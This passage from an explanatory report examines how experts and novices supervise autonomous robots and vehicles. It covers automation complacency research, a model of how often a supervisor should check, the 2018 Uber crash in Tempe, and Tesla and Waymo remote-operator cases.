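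Jiang and colleagues also asked who should start an intervention. All but two participants, who had no preference, were willing to help a robot that asked, and most wanted the robot to ask explicitly. The researchers describe this preference as especially strong among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on the answers. The experiment therefore gives little support to their proposal that robots should prompt novices more often than experts.

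If robots requested help, supervisors would have to guess somewhat less about when to step in, but only if the robots could report their own confidence accurately. In the third tunnel, the robot was driving normally while it made its mistake, so a robot designed to request help only when stuck would not have requested it.

### What do experts do with real robots?

Jiang and colleagues based their simulator on the software of a team that had competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's contest in which robots search underground for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied the team's real robots in 16 missions.

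Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs in caves, in which the operators drove the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The other twelve were half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane, with two operators who had each taken part in about 100 earlier runs. An operator directed three or four robots through the course in one mission, then watched them search it by themselves in the next, when he could confirm what they found but not steer them.

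With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 without one. Two safety-related events occurred in the missions with an operator and three in those without. Robinson and colleagues report this as a 34% lower rate with an operator, at one event per 563 minutes of robot time instead of one per 371. However, five events can't be split more evenly than two and three, so this is no real evidence that the operators made the robots safer.

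The operators' comments describe one case where experts would have done better to wait and another where stepping in might have helped. One operator recalled a cave run outside the controlled missions in which the operators lost confidence in the robots, took over and rolled them over, damaging the hardware. In one of the missions without steering, an operator watched a four-legged robot walk into long grass and fall. He thought he would have moved it away if allowed, and that this might have prevented the fall.

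After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for". About 100 hours of practice had apparently left him too pessimistic, the opposite of what the safety writers would predict. The operators could still come to trust the robots too much. In the missions that changed their minds, the robots had a safety-related event about once every six hours of robot time, and a few good runs are little evidence about rarer failures. Growing trust may also lead a supervisor to check less over time.

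The simulated tunnels had only one robot, but an operator who takes the joystick for one of several robots can't attend to the others. When the operators could steer, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly detected object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. By the threshold formula, a supervisor with several robots should therefore wait for a somewhat higher probability of trouble before taking over any one of them. An emergency stop takes only a moment, so the need to attend to other robots is a much weaker reason to delay a stop that could prevent an injury.

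Mood affected the operators' decisions too. One said that problems with the robot had left him in a worse mood than the day before and that he had wanted to intervene more often, though he also wondered whether the course was just harder. When a supervisor steps in on one day is therefore an uncertain guide to how they perceive the risk in general.

Most importantly, the operators were not responsible for stopping a dangerous robot. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot and decided when it had become too dangerous. One operator said that he could "offload that worry to them" and did not concentrate much on safety. His early or late interventions were mostly decisions about speed and coverage. Robinson and colleagues did not study the observers' judgement. They also had no novices to compare with the operators, because the system was too difficult for less experienced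 staff to run.

### Does skill at the controls make someone a better judge of when to stop?

Two other studies compared experts and novices who controlled robots by hand. *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) describes a method that estimates an operator's skill and adjusts how much the robots do for themselves. The operators had to make several robots manipulate objects together without dropping them. Jiang and colleagues reported that novices gave stop commands more often, while experts controlled the robots more decisively.

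This looks like the pattern in the tunnels, but stopping a robot the operator is driving is a different decision from interrupting one that drives itself. A novice driver may stop to work out which way to turn the joystick, without expecting anything to go wrong. The method also sorted operators partly by how often they gave commands. If the comparison used those groups, some of the difference in stop commands could come from the sorting.

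Operators at the UK Atomic Energy Authority remotely handle equipment in places people can't safely enter. In *Factors Influencing Operator Expertise in Bilateral Telerobotic Operations*, Tugal, Abe and colleagues tested four experts with about five years' experience and six trainees with about nine months'. The operators moved two control arms, two remote arms copied the movements, and the system passed the forces back to the operators' hands. They had to sort blocks by weight, fit a rod into a tube, tighten a bolt, unwind a cable and guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it.

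The experts worked faster and more smoothly. They touched the wire 7.5 times on average, compared with 22.3 for the trainees. But they misplaced more blocks. The four experts made three errors (an average of 0.75) and the six trainees made two (0.33), which is very weak evidence of a real difference. The experts suggested in interviews that they were used to another machine, whose arms resist the operator's hands less, and this may have made it harder for them to feel the difference between the light and medium blocks. If so, habits learned on an old robot could cause a skilled operator to misread a new one.

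Recordings of the operators' eye movements may be more relevant to supervision. Trainees looked mainly at the camera whose view was closest to what they would see from behind the arms. Experts switched between several views, which helped them judge depth. A supervisor who scans like this might notice trouble sooner and step in earlier than a novice. But in the cable and wire tasks, the trainees checked more cameras than the experts did. Nobody in the study supervised an autonomous machine, so Tugal and colleagues could not measure whether wider scanning leads to better decisions about when to stop one.

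### Would experts wait as long if someone could get hurt?

None of the four studies compares experts with novices in a situation where stepping in late could injure someone. Only the tunnel experiment timed both groups supervising the same autonomous robot, and its result could easily reverse if the stakes changed. A technician who has learned that her robot usually recovers on its own may stop it promptly when a colleague walks past, or she may keep waiting out of habit.

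A researcher could test this by adding a simulated worker to some of the tunnels and setting the probability that the robot hits him. Experienced and new supervisors would watch the same recordings, press a stop button when they thought it necessary, and state how likely a collision was at that moment. Supervisors who adjusted properly to the stakes would wait longer in an empty tunnel and stop the robot sooner when the worker was there. Their stated probabilities would show whether those who stopped late underestimated the danger or tolerated it. Because participants would know that nobody could be hurt, the experiment would measure their estimates better than it would measure how much risk they would accept at work.

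## Does a reliable machine make its supervisor stop checking?

The operators who came to trust their underground robots more might also look at them less often, and so fail to notice when one needs to be stopped. Simulator experiments support this worry. People, including professionals, tend to miss failures in steady automation when they supervise it alongside other work. But a missed failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little, because checking a reliable machine takes time away from other work.

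### What is ironic about automation?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process plants, where operators control variables such as temperature and flow. She argued that engineers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet still leave the operators whatever tasks the engineers can't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Operators therefore still have to handle rare, difficult cases, but no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases.

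An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again. He will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. And he has to adjust the plant and interpret its readings during a breakdown, when the job demands more skill than usual.

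A supervisor knows less about what the plant is doing than an operator who runs it by hand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

The technician at the robot cell could slow down in the same way. Suppose her robot jammed fifty times a shift before an upgrade and now jams once a month. She used to look at the arm every few minutes to keep production going. Now she has little reason to look, so when something goes wrong she must first work out which part the arm is holding and whether it has stopped or is waiting. The arm can move 25 centimetres in each second she spends on this, even at the usual speed limit for programming.

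Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply.

Bainbridge also worried about later generations of supervisors. Many supervisors of her time still had the skills they had learned from running their plants by hand, but their successors would not have those skills. Two people with twenty years in the same kind of control room may therefore have very different experience if only one of them ever ran the plant by hand.

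She argues from examples and did not run a test, and some of her examples show people trusting automation too little. In a study by Ephrath (1980), a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

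### How well do people catch the failures of steady automation?

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues measured how well people supervise automation while busy with other tasks. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges for faults and, when it detected one, corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The software's reliability either stayed the same or changed every ten minutes.

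| Software | Faults per 10 minutes | Caught by the software | Left to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 16 | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The experiment lasted two hours over four sessions, and the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes.

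During manual practice, both groups caught faults at similarly high rates. With the software on, their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After 40 minutes, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The constant group improved when the software shut down but still did not catch up.

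Changes in the software's reliability seem to have mattered more than its level. Both groups had an average of 4.5 missed faults to catch in each block, so the number of failures doesn't explain this gap. Within the constant group, half the people had two missed faults per block and half had seven. The two halves did not perform significantly differently, although each probably had only six people, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

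*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. The first appears to be the 1992 experiment. The problem began after about 20 minutes. However, when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. Steady automation therefore made people less attentive only when they had something else to do, much as the road workers in virtual reality stopped checking for the vehicle while they concentrated on sweeping.

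Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an opinion of the software early and stop revising it unless its behaviour keeps changing. Poor feedback may also have contributed. The display confirmed a correct key press, but when a participant missed a fault, the green light stayed on and the fault disappeared after ten seconds. A participant who noticed one failure out of seven could easily have believed that the software had failed only once, and might have checked about as often as one failure seemed to warrant.

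*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, based on networks of simple connected units, that reproduces several of the main findings, including the effects of variable reliability and of occasionally handing control back to the operator. This suggests that people don't have to be smug or lazy to miss failures, although a model can fit results for the wrong reasons.

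### Do trained professionals catch more?

In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed signs of complacency. In a 2001 study, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with a cockpit alerting system than when they monitored manually.

In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without the device.

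The results are mixed. A 1989 air traffic simulation compared detection with and without a computer aid that occasionally failed, and did not find the expected loss of alertness or efficiency. If the participants had only the traffic to monitor, this fits the finding that people monitor automation well when it is their only task.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both naive and expert participants and that simple practice can't overcome it. The experiments with pilots and controllers support the claim about experts, although the pilots in the 1998 study did do better than beginners.

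People in the 1992 experiment practiced with the software for 100 minutes before it shut down, and those whose software had constant reliability did not learn to catch its failures well. This is good evidence that repetition alone is not enough to teach people to catch failures well, at least over a few hours. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the automation is deliberately made to fail and trainees find out about every failure they miss.

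Parasuraman and Manzey found a similar pattern for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid and neglect evidence that contradicts it. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows the aid's bad advice. The bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals.

In one experiment, an automated alert wrongly instructed pilots to shut off an engine. All of them did, although they insisted in an interview that they would respond to such an alert only by reducing the engine's power to idle. A questionnaire would probably have missed this bias.

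### How often should a supervisor check?

Calling a supervisor complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that this blames the operator for missing signals when poor design may be responsible. More broadly, they argued that checking a reliable system rarely can be rational, so nobody can identify complacency without first working out how often an ideal supervisor would check.

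Suppose that a machine develops *f* faults per hour on average, and that a fault does damage worth *D* per hour until someone notices it. Each check costs *c* and always reveals a fault if there is one. A supervisor who checks every *T* hours will find a fault *T*/2 hours after it starts, on average. If faults are rare compared with checks, her total cost per hour is about

*c*/*T* + *f* × *D* × *T*/2,

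which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*f* × *D*)).

The table uses invented figures and sets the cost of a check at 1.

| Machine | Average time between faults | Damage per hour from an unnoticed fault | Best time between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, low stakes | 100 hours | 50 | 2 hours |
| Reliable, low stakes | 10,000 hours | 50 | 20 hours |
| Unreliable, high stakes | 100 hours | 5,000 | 12 minutes |
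| Reliable, high stakes | 10,000 hours | 5,000 | 2 hours |

When the stakes are low, a supervisor should check the reliable machine a tenth as often as the unreliable one. She would then find half of the unreliable machine's faults within an hour, but only 5% of the reliable machine's. A researcher who compared those rates might well call her complacent, even though she checks both machines as often as she should.

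In this example, high stakes cancel the effect of reliability. The supervisor should check the reliable, high-stakes machine every two hours, even though only one check in 5,000 will find a fault. If the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year, she will make about 1,000 checks a year and find a fault about once every five years, so she will almost never see evidence that the checks are needed.

A modest underestimate of the fault rate does little harm here. If a long clean record leads the supervisor to estimate the rate at a quarter of its true value, she will check every four hours instead of every two, and her total cost will rise by 25%. If she estimates it at a hundredth, she will check every 20 hours, and the total will be about five times the minimum. To show that complacency is dangerous, researchers therefore need to measure how far a supervisor's checking falls below the best rate,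 not just show that it has declined.

The 1992 experiment had no explicit penalties of this kind. A missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, and the researchers had asked people to concentrate on the other tasks, so ignoring the gauges may have been reasonable. However, people with variable software caught many more faults without doing significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. This is the experiment's best evidence that the constant group checked too little, because it suggests they could have checked more with little effect on their other tasks.

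*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how a person should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and uses the result as a standard for judging monitoring. Applied to earlier experimental results, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency as an explanation for poor monitoring.

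The best pattern of checking in the simulation was also the same whatever the reliability of the automation. The result is different for the machines in the table, so whether a researcher judges operators complacent can depend on which losses the researcher counts. Even so, the model gives a good reason not to treat every missed failure as a sign of fading attention, since people may start with a poor strategy and gradually improve it.

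Accident investigators often use the word "complacency" without such a standard. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" among the factors in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it analysed, dating back to 2005. In a 2015 near miss, a team walked back from a work site while trains were running. They had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the label doesn't show whether they misjudged the chance of meeting a train or knew the risk and accepted it. Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, recommended in 2012 that investigators describe such behaviour in terms of risk perception and risk tolerance instead.

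### Does attention fade during a shift or over months?

Some loss of attention doesn't come from long experience and would affect a new supervisor on the first day. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, including Mackworth (1950), to argue that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Drivers of partially automated cars have a similar task, because the car steers and controls its speed while they watch the road. In one simulator experiment, people spent a 40-minute drive looking for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected hazards less well as the drive went on and when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, so at least some of them were probably struggling to keep watching rather than relaxing because they trusted the car.

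Researchers can distinguish tiredness from a habit of looking away by recording the same drivers' eyes and hands over weeks or months of road driving. Tiredness should lift after a rest, so if it were the whole explanation, drivers would begin each trip as attentively as the last. A habit would carry over to the next day, so drivers who were getting used to the automation would look away earlier or for longer in later weeks.

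Drivers who spend steadily more time looking away are not necessarily complacent. They may have learned that the car copes well on an empty motorway and badly at roadworks, and be saving their attention for the roadworks. To tell the difference, a study would have to check whether drivers watch the road in the situations where the car needs help. Telling the two apart matters for test fleets as well as private cars, since a safety driver was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

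Bainbridge's prediction about fading skill also needs more than one session to test. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults perform three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let software run one of them for ten minutes, and then take it back. The participants repeated this four times and did not perform significantly worse after taking back control. Each task was automated for only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill. A plant operator might also spend months only monitoring, which is far longer than these ten-minute breaks.

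### Which kinds of experience lead to more checking?

A supervisor can have long experience of the task, of the automation, or of the automation's failures, and each probably affects checking differently. Someone who has flown by hand knows what normal engine readings look like and may spot a fault more easily. That could explain why the pilots in the 1998 experiment caught more failures than the non-pilots. They may have done so without checking more often, because experienced people can notice more each time they look.

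People seem to monitor automation less effectively as they gain experience with it running smoothly. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was also worse when the system was more reliable or the displays were more demanding. People trusted the more reliable system more.

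These studies address the effect of experience more directly than comparisons between pilots and non-pilots do, because they tested people as their experience with the system grew. But they measured whether people detected failures, so we can't determine exactly how often people looked. In one part of the research, a single failure occurred over three sessions. That is more realistic than a failure every few minutes, but one catch or miss per person provides very little information about any individual. Three sessions also provide far less experience than ten years of working beside the same machine.

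Failures tend to make supervisors check more, at least for a while. People tend to trust automation less after they first see it fail, and their trust recovers slowly. In the 1992 experiment, the constant group caught more faults after the software shut down. But they then had 16 faults to catch every ten minutes instead of two or seven, which may partly explain the improvement.

| Experience with | Example | Likely effect | Main evidence |
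|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Running the machine by hand | Better detection, perhaps without more checking | Pilots caught more failures than non-pilots |
| The automation | Watching it work without trouble | Less checking | Monitoring declined with experience in the studies by Bailey and Scerbo |
| Its failures | Seeing it miss a fault | More checking, at least temporarily | Better detection with variable software and after the shutdown |

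A technician whose robot fails every day will probably check it more often than one whose robot rarely fails. A survey that records only years in the job could show no effect of experience, because the two kinds of experience cancel out.

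## What do accidents with trained supervisors show?

The experiments on monitoring put nobody in danger, so they can't show whether trained people keep watching when a lapse could kill someone. Accidents can show this, at least in single cases. In the best documented one, the test operator of a self-driving car was looking away from the road just before the car hit a pedestrian. Investigators had the car's data, the operator's phone records and film of her, so they could work out to within about a second what she missed, but not how dangerous she had thought it was to look away.

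### What did the car detect in Tempe?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system approached at about 45 mph with one operator on board, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

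| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
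| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer round it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object while she walked across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

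### Which brakes were off?

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, without warning the operator. It then braked hard only if maximum braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

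Removing only the one-second wait would probably have helped little. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 21 at full braking, but Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase the braking. By a rough calculation, braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later dropped the wait and raised the limit fourfold.

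The car's factory emergency braking might well have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk across the road. In 17, the braking would have slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

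### Why was the operator not watching?

A camera inside the car filmed the operator. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. On the first lap of the test route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened. On the second lap, she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but it had recorded no input from her at the time.

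The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The lower figure is a cautious estimate, measured from the moment the car came out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact. The car could stop in about 22 metres, so a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking hard and still stopped in time.

The operator had responded to a warning nineteen minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. A similar alert when the radar first detected Herzberg might have given her enough time to react. But the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path, and an operator who heard an alert for every such object would probably learn to ignore the alerts.

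The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, and she very likely wasn't checking the road enough. People who neglected the gauges in the laboratory experiments had other useful tasks, whereas her main job was to watch the road, and the software depended on her in an emergency.

The Uber crash doesn't show that experience had dulled the operator's sense of danger. She put her phone in place before she left the garage and streamed a television show for the whole trip, so her attention didn't just fade during the drive. It may have faded over her nine months in the job, or she may have watched television from her first week alone. We can't tell, because investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any earlier video of her. No one measured how likely she thought a crash was either, so she may have underestimated the danger, or recognised it and accepted the risk to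 other people.

The operator could have learned very little from her own record about how likely a crash was. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. If a crash like this happens once in 50,000 runs, an operator has a better than 99.8% chance of completing 73 runs without one. Uber had not reprimanded her and had given her a reward for her performance in late 2017.

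The Uber operator and others in her job told investigators that, in autonomous mode, they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's training also included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. If those encounters ended harmlessly, they may have persuaded operators that the car could handle such pedestrians, although its software was poorly designed to do so.

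### What had Uber changed?

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who logged events on a tablet. It said that the tablet made logging simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made the change less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

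The second person might have noticed Herzberg, and the operator would probably have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague. Both effects seem likely, though nobody tested them. Uber also made the operator's task harder when it removed the second person, because the operator then had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber could have caught the phone use, because every car had a camera facing the driver. It banned phones and could dismiss operators for using one at the wheel, but it rarely checked the videos unless someone had already reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken the rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because Uber checked so rarely, 18 is a minimum, but it suggests that the operator in Tempe was not the only one breaking the rule.

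| Level | What went wrong | What might have prevented the death |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attention | The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds | An attentive driver had at least 2 seconds to respond |
| Machine design | The software kept losing Herzberg's track, and the factory brakes were off | Volvo's brakes avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Management | Uber removed the second person and rarely checked the videos | A second person or regular checks, though nobody tested this |

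The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. This ranking is partly a convention, since either an attentive operator or the car's factory automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg. The management failures are harder to connect to the last few seconds before the crash, but they could affect every car in the fleet, so I would address them first to prevent other accidents.

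### How obvious was the danger beforehand?

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects even careful reconstructions. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood by the central reservation in dark clothes with a bicycle, and he could see her from 194 metres away. But he knew someone would be there, and at 5 mph he would have taken nearly a minute and a half to cover that distance, which takes less than ten seconds at 45 mph.

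The car's video is misleading in the opposite direction, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much better lit than it looks in the recording. Drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lanes, so the investigators' lower estimate starts where the road straightens. A better test would show drivers many similar stretches of road at full speed, most of them without a pedestrian.

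Managers' decisions also look worse in hindsight. Uber had records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. A manager reading that list in early 2018 might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem. But Uber was already training operators to expect jaywalkers, so it can hardly call a collision with one unforeseeable.

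### What does "31 of 37" mean?

Safety writers often cite an older aviation study as evidence that people monitor badly. The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them (84%), a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. These failures made up 70 of the 302 errors that the NTSB identified. According to Sumwalt's *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*, 76% of these failures involved not catching something that helped cause the accident.

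The 84% figure doesn't measure how often pilots monitor badly. Suppose that pilots make 1,000 dangerous errors and that every error their colleagues miss leads to an accident. If the colleagues catch 990, there will be 10 accidents. If they catch only 500, there will be 500 accidents. All the accidents involve a monitoring failure in both cases, even though the colleagues miss fifty times as many errors in the second. To compare how well the colleagues monitored, we would also need to count the errors they caught on flights that landed safely.

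The study also included only accidents that involved the crew, so the 84% figure does not apply to all airline accidents. The NTSB could not always tell whether a pilot had missed an error or had seen it and said nothing. A co-pilot who notices a low fuel reading but stays silent to avoid contradicting the captain may perceive the risk accurately. Most importantly for supervisors of machines, the study counted failures to monitor other people.

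### Tesla's remote operators

More recent cases involve Tesla's robotaxis, which a remote operator can take over and drive when they get stuck. By October 2026, Lambert (2026) had counted five crashes under remote control in reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*). The details in the table come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, except for the last column, which shows how far each car would travel if the radio link delayed a command by an assumed half a second.

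| Crash | What the car hit | Speed | Travel in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Kerb and metal fence | 8 mph | 1.8 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph | 2.0 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | – | – |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 9 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph | 22 cm |

The regulator's reports have a field for who was operating the car, and both August reports list a remote operator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes file 13781-15395, which also formally classifies a crash as a remote-operator collision. For other crashes, readers have only Tesla's description of events, so a different reading could change the count of five. In late November, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, also reported five remote interventions, which may be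 the same ones.

In all five Tesla crashes, the operator had already taken over, so the crashes are evidence of mistakes made while driving remotely. They show almost nothing about whether remote operators notice hazards or step in soon enough. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator steered late because she missed the hazard. A supervisor can also see a hazard in time and still respond too late, because she hesitates or expects the car to recover.

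The mistakes could have several causes. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* points to delay in the link, limited camera angles and the lack of physical sensation. Delay could explain a mistake at 8 or 9 mph, when the car travels about two metres in half a second. At 0.4 mph, delay would matter only if the gap was a few centimetres wide. The operator in Dallas may therefore have had a poor view of the car's side or misjudged its width. An operator can also steer the wrong way even with a perfect view and no delay.

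Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car during each of the first two crashes. In July 2025, the monitor could not get the car moving and asked for help. The remote operator then accelerated, turned left and drove into the fence. The monitor may have had no time to react, or the monitor and the operator may each have relied on the other to watch for obstacles, as an operator of the underground robots relied on the safety observers.

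### Why five crashes don't give a crash rate

Lambert notes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But companies file these reports after crashes, so the data would not include a takeover that went well. UA.News points out that Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in. They would have crashed in one takeover out of ten if they had stepped in 50 times, but in one out of 10,000 if they had stepped in 50,000 times.

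Even with the total, five crashes would give only a rough estimate of the operators' crash rate. The true rate could easily be a third of the observed one or more than twice as high. Comparing the operators' rate with the software's would also be unfair, because operators take over where the software has already got stuck, such as in a narrow alley. Veteran technicians look careless for the same reason if they get the hardest faults. A fair comparison would need someone in the driver's seat to attempt the same manoeuvres.

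The total number of reports has the same weakness. Tesla had 36 robotaxi reports by October, up from 22 in July, but its cars may also have driven much further. We also don't know how long any of the remote operators had done the job, so we can't tell from the five crashes whether experience made the operators better or worse.

Such counts can easily mislead, as the crashes of Tesla's newer Cybercab show. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives eight crashes in the first two months of service. Four happened in driverless service at no more than 5 mph, and four with a test driver on board, including one at 53 mph on a highway (AutoSpies, *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes*). Both crashes with reported injuries were in high-speed runs with a test driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Speed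 is a much simpler explanation for this pattern than the presence of a test driver, so it would be a mistake to conclude that test drivers make the cars more dangerous.

### Waymo's remote staff give advice

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that its remote staff do not drive its cars, with one exception. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter from Waymo to Senator Ed Markey. According to the letter, a car requests help in ambiguous situations, usually gets advice within seconds and can reject the advice. The exception is that some US staff can move a stopped car a short distance at about 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said that this had never happened outside training.

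Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* puts the fleet at several thousand cars. If 3,000 were on the road at once, each assistant would be responsible for about 43. Nobody could monitor that many cars properly, but Waymo says its assistants don't watch cars and wait for trouble. In this report's terms, they are not really supervisors, and the car has to notice hazards itself. Tesla does not seem to have published a comparable staffing figure.

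Waymo made these claims in its own defence, and the arrangement also makes its staff's mistakes harder to count. Remote assistants can suggest a lane or a path, but the software still does the driving. If a car followed bad advice and hit something, a list of crashes under remote control would probably leave that crash out. Waymo could therefore have a count of zero even if its remote staff had contributed to crashes.

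A car can request help only after it detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sent a request for advice when its classification first changed, 5.2 seconds before impact, a reply that took several seconds could have arrived too late to stop the car.

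## Which training restores an accurate sense of danger?

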